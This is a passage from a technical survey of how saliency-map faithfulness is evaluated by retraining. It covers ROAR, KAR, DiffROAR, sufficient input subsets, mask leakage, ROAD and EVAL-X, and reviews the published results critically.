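KAR differs from ROAR only in step 2, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with the mean. Keeping the top 10% is the same as removing the bottom 90%, so KAR is ROAR with the ranking reversed.

Hooker's group used a random ranking of pixels and a Sobel filter as control maps, neither of which uses the model. The Sobel filter picks out edges by scoring each pixel on how sharply the brightness changes around it. This control is useful because a saliency map that traces the outline of a dog looks convincing, even though the outline can be drawn without the model. If a method can't beat both controls, there is no evidence that its maps contain anything specific to the model.

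The test requires a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 saliency methods, including variants, on three datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They ran both ROAR and KAR at five fractions of pixels removed or kept, which required 540 altered datasets, and trained five ResNet-50 networks on each, for 2,700 training runs. They also had to compute a map for every image with every method, and ImageNet alone has 1.28 million training images. Later researchers have mostly chosen smaller datasets. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, give the amount of computation as their reason for running ROAR on CIFAR-10.

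### What retraining changes

On clean ImageNet images, the networks reached 76.68% accuracy. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels without retraining cut accuracy to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered about five-sixths of the lost accuracy, so most of the drop in the ordinary removal test can't have come from a lack of information in the remaining pixels. A random tenth of a photograph's pixels still contains most of what a network needs to classify it, presumably because neighbouring pixels are so similar.

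Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data, where they knew which features were informative. Each example has 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

Here z, η and ε are random, and the label is whether z is positive. The fixed vector a is zero except in its first four entries, so only the first four features depend on z. The fixed vector d spreads the same disturbance, η, over all 16. They fitted a linear model and tried three rankings of the features: the correct one, a random one, and the correct one reversed, which puts the 12 uninformative features first.

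Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the reversed ranking, as it would under a good one. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the four informative ones remained. Hooker's group take this as proof that the test needs retraining.

But the formula suggests that the ordinary test wasn't entirely wrong. The disturbance η is typically about ten times as large as the signal in the four informative features, so a good linear model uses the other twelve to estimate η and subtract it. In a simpler case, if x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, then x₁ − x₂ gives z exactly, although x₂ alone contains no information about the class. Setting x₂ to zero ruins the predictions of a model that computes this difference. The model depends on x₂, so a map that gave x₂ a high score would be faithful. ROAR correctly identifies which features contain information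 about the class, but a trained model can also depend on other features.

### The 2019 results

The table gives the ImageNet accuracies (%) at the most extreme setting for the two controls and five of the methods. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are variants of SmoothGrad, used here with 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores instead of the average.

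| Map | ROAR, top 90% removed (lower is better) | KAR, only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 53.38 |

The 53.38 for VarGrad may be a misprint for 63.38, since VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared otherwise have similar KAR scores.

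In ROAR, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues write that this held for every fraction of pixels removed, but their own figures show a small exception at 10%, where guided backpropagation beat the random ranking on all three datasets. The gap was clearest on Birdsnap, where accuracy fell to 58.47%, against 60.11% for the random ranking. Plain SmoothGrad was no better, even though it takes 15 times the computation. On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest left an accuracy of 65.02%, barely below the 66.65% for untouched images.

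SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, however, beat the random ranking by more than 50 points on ImageNet. The sign of the scores explains part of this difference. Hooker's group ranked pixels by signed score, so pixels with strong evidence against the class went to the bottom of the ranking and remained after the top 90% were removed. When the group squared the scores of the three simple methods, without adding noisy copies, all three became slightly better than random. The finding that these methods are no better than random therefore applies to signed scores, and displaying or ranking absolute values should give a somewhat better result.

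Squaring alone explains only a small part of the gain, and Hooker and colleagues leave explaining the rest to future work. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. When a whole object is missing, the new model has no neighbouring pixels to infer it from. This may be part of the reason compact maps do well in ROAR.

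These 2019 findings cover one architecture and leave out Grad-CAM. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found a similar result for some of the same methods on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (another approximation of Shapley values), accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better, as did three methods, including their own, that search for the part of an image or hidden layer needed for the prediction. The ROAR results therefore don't show that saliency methods fail in general.

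Hooker's group conclude that KAR distinguishes poorly between methods because the scores lie in a narrow range. That is fair for ImageNet, but on Birdsnap the range is wider and the results complicate the main conclusion. Integrated gradients, which did worse than a random ranking in ROAR, beat it by 25 points in KAR when only 10% of the pixels were kept (62.64% accuracy against 37.24%).

ROAR and KAR rank saliency methods in nearly opposite orders on this dataset. Across the 12 methods in the published table, the rank correlation between ROAR at 90% and KAR at 10% is −0.90. VarGrad applied to guided backpropagation is the best of the 12 in ROAR and the worst in KAR. Signed scores probably account for some of this. If both ends of a ranking contain strong evidence, the new model does well whichever end the tester keeps, so the method scores well in KAR and poorly in ROAR. A claim that a method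 passed or failed "the retraining test" is therefore incomplete unless the test is specified.

### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, combine the two ends of the ranking in one number:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k kept − accuracy with only the bottom k kept

Each accuracy comes from a new model trained on the altered images. A positive value means that the highly ranked pixels are more useful for classification than the low-ranked ones, a negative value means the opposite, and a random ranking averages zero. Shah and colleagues argue that ROAR isn't sufficient because it looks at only one end. (They describe this as the top end, but KAR measures the top, and ROAR measures what remains at the bottom.)

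The ImageNet table above is enough to calculate DiffROAR at 10%, since keeping the bottom 10% of pixels means removing the top 90%. Subtracting the ROAR column from the KAR column gives 0.1 for the random ranking, 0.9 for the gradient, 2.2 for integrated gradients and 52.2 for SmoothGrad-Squared. On this measure the simple methods are slightly better than random instead of worse, because strong evidence at both ends of their rankings no longer counts against them.

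Shah and colleagues studied only the gradient, ranking pixels by its absolute value. They compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which are harder to fool because they learn from images altered slightly to cause mistakes. They varied k from 5% to 100% and averaged five runs per setting. The four datasets were SVHN (photographed house numbers), Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with 80,000 images in 10 broad classes.

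The standard networks gave mixed results:

- On SVHN, a simple two-layer network had a positive DiffROAR at every k below 100%.
- On Fashion MNIST, the same type of network did no better than random for most values of k.
- On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, standard ResNets had a negative DiffROAR whenever k was below 40%, so new models learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

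Adversarially trained networks had positive values on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training increased them. On SVHN with 10% of the pixels kept, these networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than standard networks. On CIFAR-10, replacing pixels with random noise instead of zeros didn't change the results, which is what retraining should achieve.

Because nobody knows which pixels a real network uses, Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, where they did know. Each image has two halves, stacked in random order. One half contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same pattern of lines in every image. Networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking out the line pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Even so, the gradients of standard networks highlighted the line pattern as well as the digit.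 The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues propose that the gradient also marks places where a digit appears in other images. When they put the digit in the top half of every image, standard networks' gradients highlighted only the top half. The explanation fits what a gradient measures, because drawing part of a digit over the line pattern would affect the output. They accept that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but point out that someone who uses the map to see what mattered in a particular image will draw the wrong conclusion.

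### Sufficient input subsets

KAR tests whether the kept pixels are enough for a new model trained on them. *What made you do this?*, by Carter and colleagues, describes sufficient input subsets, which need only be enough for the original model. The model's output stays at or above a threshold τ when average values replace all features outside the subset, but falls below τ if any one feature is dropped from the subset.

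Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the method uses backward selection:

1. Start with the full input. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the output least, and repeat until every feature is masked.
2. Go back through the masked features, starting with the last one masked, and restore them one at a time until the output reaches τ. The restored features are the first subset.
3. Set that subset aside and search the remaining features in the same way. Stop when the remaining features together no longer reach τ.

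For the toy model f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0x₄, with zero as the masking value and τ = 5, backward selection masks x₄, x₃, x₂ and x₁ in that order. Restoring x₁ gives 4, which is below τ, and adding x₂ gives 6, so the subset is x₁ and x₂. The remaining features give only 1, so the search ends. The subset would be x₁ alone with τ = 4, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ with τ = 7, so a reported subset is hard to interpret without its threshold.

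The method handles redundancy well because it can return several subsets. In the two-dog example, where either dog is enough, it returns each dog as a separate subset. If the model needed both dogs, the method would return one subset containing both.

Carter's group compared their subsets with the top features from integrated gradients, LIME and single-feature masking, in networks that rated beers from written reviews. When these methods could select only as many words as the sufficient subset contained, their selections often failed to reach the threshold. When the methods could add words until they reached it, they needed considerably more. This comparison favours backward selection, which uses the model's output on masked inputs to choose the words in the first place. (ERASER's sufficiency score rests on the same quantity.)

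A second, more independent experiment compared the sufficient subsets with short DNA sequences that biologists had already catalogued as binding sites for proteins called transcription factors. Across 422 datasets, the subsets matched these sequences more closely than the other methods' selections did. This is good evidence that the subsets can recover a real pattern, if the networks had learned the same pattern that biologists had found.

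### When a sufficient subset looks meaningless

In their later paper on overinterpretation, Carter and colleagues combined backward selection with retraining. They used a trained network to select 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 image, about 51 out of 1,024, and set the rest to zero. Then they trained new networks on these images alone. As a control, they also trained networks on a random 5% of the pixels. The table gives the test accuracy (%) of networks trained and tested on the same type of image:

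| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.49 | 50.25 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.96 | 51.27 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 92.60 | 53.66 |

Four people classifying 100 of the selected subsets averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people on full images and 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, a faster version of backward selection kept 10% of the pixels, and a new Inception v3 network reached 71.4% on them, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on full images. Hooker's group reached 63.53% with a random 10% of pixels, though with a different network, so the gap between selected and random pixels is probably much smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

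Carter's group call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They argue that the selected pixels contain genuine statistical patterns, because new networks trained on them can apply what they learned to test images. Some of the ImageNet examples look like ordinary shortcuts. The pixels selected for a pizza were mostly the edge of the plate and the table, and those for a traffic light included patches of sky.

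Their supplementary results suggest another explanation for some of the CIFAR-10 accuracy. A ResNet20 trained on pixels selected by a ResNet18 reached 94.88%, above its 92.52% on full images. A ResNet18 trained on a ResNet20's selections reached 92.53%, well below its usual 95.17%. In all six combinations they tried, the accuracy was close to that of the network that selected the pixels. The new networks therefore seem to be learning the selecting network's decisions. This is possible because the selecting network chose pixels to support its own prediction, even in the test images, so its choice of pixels can reveal that prediction. When the positions alone reveal it, this is mask leakage. The random control can't rule out this explanation, because random positions reveal nothing about the prediction.

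This doesn't affect the finding that the original networks were slightly more confident about the selected 5% of pixels than about full images. It would therefore be a mistake to prefer a saliency method because its maps look more sensible.

The network may not rely on exactly the pixels in a sufficient subset when it is given the whole image, because an image can contain many such subsets. On CIFAR-10, the original search and the faster one found sufficient subsets in different places. For ResNet20, pixels were concentrated along the bottom edge only because of how the search broke ties.

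### The retrained model is not the model explained

Like fine-tuning, retraining produces a different model from the one that the saliency maps explain. In Carter's results, a ResNet18 trained on the selected 5% of pixels classified only 20.86% of full images correctly, so it had learned something very different from the ordinary ResNet18.

Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after removal, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. This is a good argument, because if no network can do well with the remaining pixels, the original model, which did do well, must have used at least some of the removed ones. The argument makes a large drop meaningful, but it doesn't show that the model used all of the removed pixels or that the map ranked them correctly relative to one another.

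The argument is much weaker when accuracy doesn't drop. Hooker's group say that the removed pixels were then either useless to the model or redundant with others. If they were redundant, the map may have been right, because a new model can learn to use evidence that the original one ignored. So a bad ROAR score is weaker evidence against a saliency method than a good score is for it.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR makes the same assumption, and call it the main limitation of both tests. In its defense, they cite research in which networks with the same architecture learned similar features in separate training runs. Carter's finding that one ResNet18's selected pixels were nearly useless to another ResNet18 is evidence against the assumption, although those pixels were only 5% of the image, which is an extreme case. The BlockMNIST experiment is a better defense, because Shah's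 group could check the original network directly, without retraining, and found the same difference between standard and adversarially trained networks. That supports their conclusion about gradients, though it can't guarantee that retraining gives the right answer for another method or dataset.

### Redundant features and recursive ROAR

Redundant features can make a faithful map appear useless. Suppose that in the earlier dataset with three features, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the original model uses only x₁. A faithful map gives x₁ a high score and the other two zero. When the tester removes x₁, the retrained model uses x₂ instead and still reaches 100% accuracy. Whether accuracy falls at the next step depends on how the tester breaks the tie between x₂ and x₃. If the tester removes x₃ next, accuracy stays at 100%, and the faithful map scores no better than one that ranked the coin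 toss first.

Hooker and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy at many levels of removal. If several features are redundant, accuracy should fall sharply once the last of them is removed, and the curve will show where this happens. This helps when the map ranks all the redundant features above the uninformative ones, but not in the example above, where the map need not rank them that way. In some datasets no ranking can help. Shah and colleagues describe one in which all the features are positive for one class and negative for the other. Any single feature is then enough to identify the class, so every map has a DiffROAR of zero.

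Another remedy is to recompute the maps after each round of retraining. Hooker's group say this is necessary for models that ignore some of their inputs, such as very simple decision trees. They considered it unnecessary for deep networks, and it would have taken too much computation in their experiments.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) bases a test for text, called recursive ROAR, on this step. The tester masks a fraction of the highest-scoring words, for example 10%, and retrains the model. New maps from the retrained model determine which of the remaining words to mask next, and the process repeats until none are left. At each stage, the model should do worse than one trained on texts with the same number of random words masked. In the example with a copied feature, the first map removes x₁. The retrained model has to use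 x₂, so the second map ranks x₂ above the coin toss. Removing x₂ lowers accuracy to 50%, so the faithful method now does well on the test.

Madsen and colleagues tested four ways of scoring words on eight datasets. They used a transformer (RoBERTa) and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a text word by word) with an attention mechanism. They found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. Hooker's group, by contrast, described their results for images as remarkably consistent across datasets. A ranking of saliency methods from ImageNet may therefore be a poor guide to choosing one for a language model.

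If the maps are recomputed after each round of retraining, the rounds have to run one after another. After the first round, the maps also explain the retrained models, so the final score describes the saliency method and not any map of the original model. A later paper, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), keeps the recomputation but drops the repeated training. Its model is fine-tuned once to handle masked words, much like the models that Hase's group trained on incomplete texts. The tester can then alternate between masking words and recomputing the map on the same model, while a separate check confirms at each stage that the masked text still resembles the training data.

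## How a retrained model's accuracy can mislead

A retrained model can use anything in the altered images that correlates with the class, including the shape of the removed region. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes, and a saliency map gives its highest scores to the left half of every class-0 image and the right half of every class-1 image. When ROAR removes the highest-scoring half of the pixels, it turns the left half of each class-0 image and the right half of each class-1 image grey. The retrained model can then classify every image by which side is grey, so it reaches 100% accuracy whatever the pictures show. High accuracy after removal is supposed to mean that the removed pixels were unimportant, so the map gets the worst possible ROAR score.

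KAR keeps the top-ranked half of the pixels and turns the other half grey. The grey pixels are now in the opposite half, but their positions still reveal the class, so accuracy is 100% again. High accuracy in KAR is supposed to mean that the kept pixels are sufficient, so the same map gets the best possible score. DiffROAR, the difference between the two accuracies, is zero, as it would be for a random ranking.

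Mask leakage can also make a good map look bad. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A reasonable map marks the object and ROAR cuts it out, but the hole still shows which side the object was on, so the retrained model still gets the answer right.

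To check for leakage, the tester trains a new classifier on the masks alone, as black-and-white pictures of which pixels are missing, and compares its test accuracy with chance. In the example with the two halves, it would reach 100%, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy above chance means that the retrained model could have learned the class from the pattern of missing pixels, so the retrained model's accuracy no longer measures only what the remaining pixels contain. This doesn't prove that the saliency method is at fault, because even a map that neatly covers a dog produces a dog-shaped mask.

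### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues use mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, to separate the two. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The terms have these meanings:

- I(x′; C) is what the altered image reveals about the class. It limits how accurate a retrained model can be.
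- I(x′; C | M) is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask. The test is meant to measure this.
- I(C; M) is what the mask reveals by itself.
- I(C; M | x′) is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered image. Rong and colleagues call this the mitigator because it cancels the leak.

Suppose the pictures in the two-halves example contain no information about the class. With two equally common classes, the class label carries 1 bit of information, and the mask reveals all of it. The altered image already shows which half is grey, so the mask adds no information to it and the mitigator is zero. The equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1 − 0, and the whole outcome comes from the leak. If the tester instead fills the gap so well that nobody can tell which half is missing, the mitigator rises to 1 bit and the outcome is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, the correct value.

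The amount of information an input carries about its class limits the best possible accuracy but doesn't determine it exactly. With two equally common classes, half a bit of information puts that accuracy between 75% and 89%.

The group measured the leak on CIFAR-10 with integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each in its plain form and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. A ResNet-18 given only the masks reached almost 80% accuracy for integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, compared with 84.5% for the ordinary network on full images and 10% for guessing. They also trained a small network to tell replaced pixels from original ones. It made almost no mistakes when the replacement was the mean colour, so a model trained on those images could recover the mask almost perfectly.

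### Noisy linear imputation and ROAD

Their remedy is to fill the gaps in a way that hides them. Noisy linear imputation works like this:

1. Write an equation for each removed pixel, setting it equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1.
2. Put in the values of the neighbours that are still there. Neighbours that are also missing stay in the equation as unknowns.
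3. Solve all the equations together.
4. Add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't recognise a filled pixel by the fact that it is an exact average.

For example, a missing pixel with direct neighbours of 0.6 and diagonal neighbours of 0.3 gets the value 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5 before the method adds noise. If two adjacent pixels p and q are missing, their equations might be p = 0.5 + q/6 and q = 0.3 + p/6, which give p = 0.57 and q = 0.39. The method works because neighbouring pixels are very similar. On CIFAR-10, direct neighbours have a correlation of 0.89.

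The detector network was much worse at spotting these filled pixels. Pixels filled by a generative network were even harder to detect, but that network sometimes added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's body, and produced artefacts when most of the image was missing.

Closing the leak changed ROAR more than KAR. The table gives accuracies (%) after retraining on CIFAR-10 images with half of the pixels replaced, for two of the eight methods:

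| Method | Top half removed, mean colour | Top half removed, noisy linear | Top half kept, mean colour | Top half kept, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 74.95 | 67.52 | 81.34 | 81.31 |
| Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 73.37 | 70.47 | 69.83 | 69.82 |

Hiding the gaps lowered accuracy for integrated gradients with SmoothGrad by more than seven points when the top-ranked half of the pixels was removed, which counts in the method's favour. It made no difference when that half was kept, probably because the kept pixels already contained whatever the mask could reveal.

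ROAD, short for remove and debias, combines noisy linear imputation with an ordinary removal test. The tester fills the gaps and measures the accuracy of the original model without retraining it. To justify skipping the retraining, Rong's group ranked the eight methods under different set-ups and calculated the rank correlations between the rankings:

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed value | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food-101, fixed value | Food-101, noisy linear |
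|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

There are good reasons to skip retraining. On both datasets, noisy linear imputation gave similar rankings with and without retraining. Skipping it also cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Another advantage of ROAD is that it tests the model the maps were supposed to explain.

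The claim that ROAD gives consistent results for the two removal orders is weaker. It holds on CIFAR-10, but on Food-101 ROAD's MoRF and LeRF rankings showed no agreement, and replacing pixels with a fixed value gave more consistent rankings. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves on Food-101 lie very close together, so small differences can change the ranking. They also say that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, found that ROAD did no better than simple baselines on more varied models and datasets. Their benchmark covers eight saliency methods, six architectures and four datasets.

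Leakage also can't easily explain the improvement from 0.01 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 without retraining. The original model never trained on images with gaps, so it could not have learned which gaps go with which class. A more likely explanation is that the filled images resembled its training images more than images with grey pixels did.

### Saliency methods that learn to encode the label

Leakage is accidental in most saliency methods, but some methods can learn it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train one network, the selector, to choose the important features of any input in one quick step. A second network, the predictor, predicts the label from those features alone. Many of these methods train the two networks together and reward them when the predictor is right.

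The selector sees the whole input, so it can work out the label and encode it in the positions it selects. With handwritten digits, it might keep one pixel in the top row for a 0, the next pixel along for a 1, and so on. All of these pixels may be black, but the predictor can learn which digit each position stands for. One such method, L2X, selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor reached 96.0% accuracy.

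KAR wouldn't expose this, because the new model trains on the selected pixels and can learn the same code. ROAR has the same weakness, since the missing pixels mark the same positions. Jethani and colleagues therefore propose EVAL-X, a separate evaluation model trained on inputs with random features missing, so there is no code to learn. On the single pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, close to guessing among ten digits.

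The group also used this principle to build a saliency method, REAL-X, which trains its selector against a predictor that has learned from random selections. REAL-X did well in their numerical tests and when radiologists evaluated it on chest X-rays.

EVAL-X resembles the models that Hase's group trained on incomplete texts, and it can also receive out-of-distribution inputs. If its random training masks usually keep about half of the pixels, an image with one pixel left is very unusual for it. EVAL-X can evaluate small selections fairly only if its training masks include them. It measures what the selected pixels reveal about the label in general, but a particular model may use those pixels differently.

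Mask leakage may explain some of the accuracy of networks trained on Carter's sufficient subsets. It would be an unlikely explanation if a model trained on random selections classified those subsets nearly as well as the networks did.

### Why blurry maps do well

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a revision of a 2023 paper, describe a different problem, which remains even when the mask reveals nothing about the class. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that says processing a signal can't add information about its source. Let A be a saliency map, Ã the same map after some processing that uses neither the model nor the data, Z the model and saliency method, and X the input. Then

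I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

So if blurring a map improves its ROAR score, the improvement can't come from extra information about the model.

They prove that this can happen using an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, each a coin toss, where the class equals x₁. The map ranks x₁ first or x₂ first, depending on the model. ROAR removes the top-ranked feature and trains a new model, which is right half the time without x₁ and always right without x₂, for an average accuracy of 75%. If every map is replaced with one that ranks x₁ first, accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better ROAR score even though the map no longer depends on the model.

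The example is rather artificial, because the replacement happens to favour the feature that determines the class. It shows that a better score is possible with less information, but not that this is common. The inequality also doesn't mean a blurred map is worse. If a map gives roughly the right score to each pixel of a dog, plus random errors, blurring averages out some of them. The pixel ranking may then be more accurate, even though the map contains no new information.

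Evidence that the shape of the gaps matters comes from a comparison of two controls, neither of which uses the model. One removes random pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same area. The table gives the accuracy (%) of retrained networks on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs:

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
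| Random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

Removing a rectangle of pixels can erase a bird's whole head, but if the removed pixels are scattered, a network can infer what is missing from the many pixels around them. Maps whose top pixels form a solid block therefore have a large advantage in ROAR, whether or not they mark the right place.

Song and colleagues then smoothed real saliency maps on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200, either by blurring them or by replacing each score with the highest score nearby. They removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the highest nearby score improved it in 74. Many of the differences were small, so the counts are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Grad-CAM was an exception, with mixed results, presumably because its maps are already so coarse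 that smoothing hardly changes them.

They also measured how much neighbouring pixels differed in each map. Without added blur, a linear fit to this measure explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Each fit covers only about ten maps, however. Methods that find whole objects could also be better methods, so the correlation can't show how much of their success comes from shape alone.

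ROAD had the same tendency, with improvements in 78 and 76 of the 81 comparisons. This makes sense because its noisy linear imputation fills a gap from neighbouring pixels. It can almost restore a single missing pixel, but the middle of a large hole has few known pixels nearby. However, the paper describes ROAD's scores as accuracy after retraining, a step ROAD normally skips, so the result may not apply fully to the usual version.

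Zhang and colleagues had already tried smoothing in 2021, to find out why their method, InputIBA, did slightly worse in ROAR on CIFAR-10 than Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations. InputIBA adds noise to the input and looks for the pixels that must stay clear to preserve the prediction, while extremal perturbations searches for a smooth mask. The researchers suspected that the other two methods did better because their maps were smoother, and when they smoothed InputIBA's maps, the gap closed.

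They concluded that all of these methods find important features and that small differences between them in ROAR mean little. That seems right, and it fits what Song's group found later. But they didn't smooth the maps from integrated gradients, which did far worse, so their experiment doesn't show whether smoothing would have closed that larger gap too.

### Negative evidence that ROAR leaves behind

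In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why ROAR rates theoretically sound methods so poorly. They attribute this to the pixels with strongly negative scores that ROAR leaves in the image, because these often contain a lot of information about the class.

Pixels on the object can get negative scores, even in a perfectly accurate map. Suppose a model gives "husky" and "wolf" a probability of 50% each. Pointed ears then raise the logit for "husky" by 1 and the logit for "wolf" by 2. The probability of "husky" falls to 27%, so the ears get a negative score for "husky", although they are evidence for it. After ROAR removes the pixels with positive scores, the ears remain, and a new model can use them to tell huskies from boats and teapots.

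In one example, Cai and colleagues scored pixels with integrated gradients, removed 90% of them and retrained the model. Keeping the highest-scoring pixels gave over 20% higher accuracy than ROAR did. Removing pixels by the absolute value of their scores gave the lowest accuracy, 6% below random removal.

This fits the small improvement that Hooker's group got by squaring the scores. Cai's group add a theory of why it happens, and they recommend keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. They call this KEAR, but it is the same procedure as KAR. They argue that ROAR requires a map to identify every pixel with information about the class, including those the model never used, while KAR tests only whether the map identified pixels that the model used.

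They also offer versions that need less computation. KAFT keeps the top pixels and fine-tunes the original model on a sample of the altered images. KAFT-C fine-tunes only the last layer, so the rest of the network still processes images as the original did. They say it is 100 times faster than KAR when it uses 10% of the data and 10% of the usual training time. Another test, |RAFT-C|, removes pixels by the size of their scores and also fine-tunes only the last layer.

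The difference between the two tests gives one score, the area between their accuracy curves. It is similar to DiffROAR, and higher is better:

| Model and dataset | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Smoothed integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 | not tested |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 | not tested |
| EfficientNet-B0, STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 | not tested |
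| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 | 30.07 |
| SwinT, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 | 30.05 |

On the three smaller datasets, ROAR scored the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients below a random ranking when 90% of the pixels were removed. The tests that keep the top pixels ranked integrated gradients first every time. Cai's group treat this as evidence for their tests because they had theoretical grounds to expect integrated gradients to win. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since such a test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. They also replaced removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, and Blücher's results suggest such a match can raise a method's score.

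The results for SwinT, a transformer, are more informative because they went against expectations. Integrated gradients was barely better than random, possibly because its scores can cancel out. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², with input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero, the gradient is zero along the whole path from the baseline, so both features score zero. But removing either one alone raises the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the points along the path avoids this problem, which may be why the smoothed version did so well.

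Keeping the top pixels also has weaknesses that Cai's experiments don't address. Mask leakage raises a KAR score, as in the example with the two halves. The main experiments don't include a classifier trained on the masks alone. Fine-tuning only the last layer should make a code in the masks harder to learn, but this needs checking.

The shape of the map also matters in KAR, which probably favours scattered maps where ROAR favours solid ones. In Song's experiment, a model trained on the 10% of pixels left after random removal reached 61.95% accuracy, while one trained on the 10% left around a large rectangle reached 5.33%. A new model can learn far more from scattered pixels than from the same number in one place. This difference between KAR and ROAR may partly explain why they ranked methods in nearly opposite orders on Birdsnap.

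### What remains of the 2019 ranking

The best-known finding of Hooker's group was that the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse in ROAR than a random ranking. This no longer looks like good evidence that these methods' maps are uninformative. ROAR left the methods' strongest negative evidence in the image, the scattered pixels it removed were easy to infer from their neighbours, and filling them with the mean colour made every gap visible. Each of these raises the retrained model's accuracy, which makes a method look worse.

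Leakage can't explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because it can only raise accuracy and their accuracies on ImageNet were very low. The pixels they removed must have contained most of the information about the class. But they beat a random ranking of single pixels by just over 50 points with 90% of pixels removed, and on CUB-200 a random rectangle beat that kind of ranking by 57 points. The two methods tended to remove whole objects, so a fair comparison would need random maps with equally solid shapes. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of their lead came from identifying the pixels the model used.

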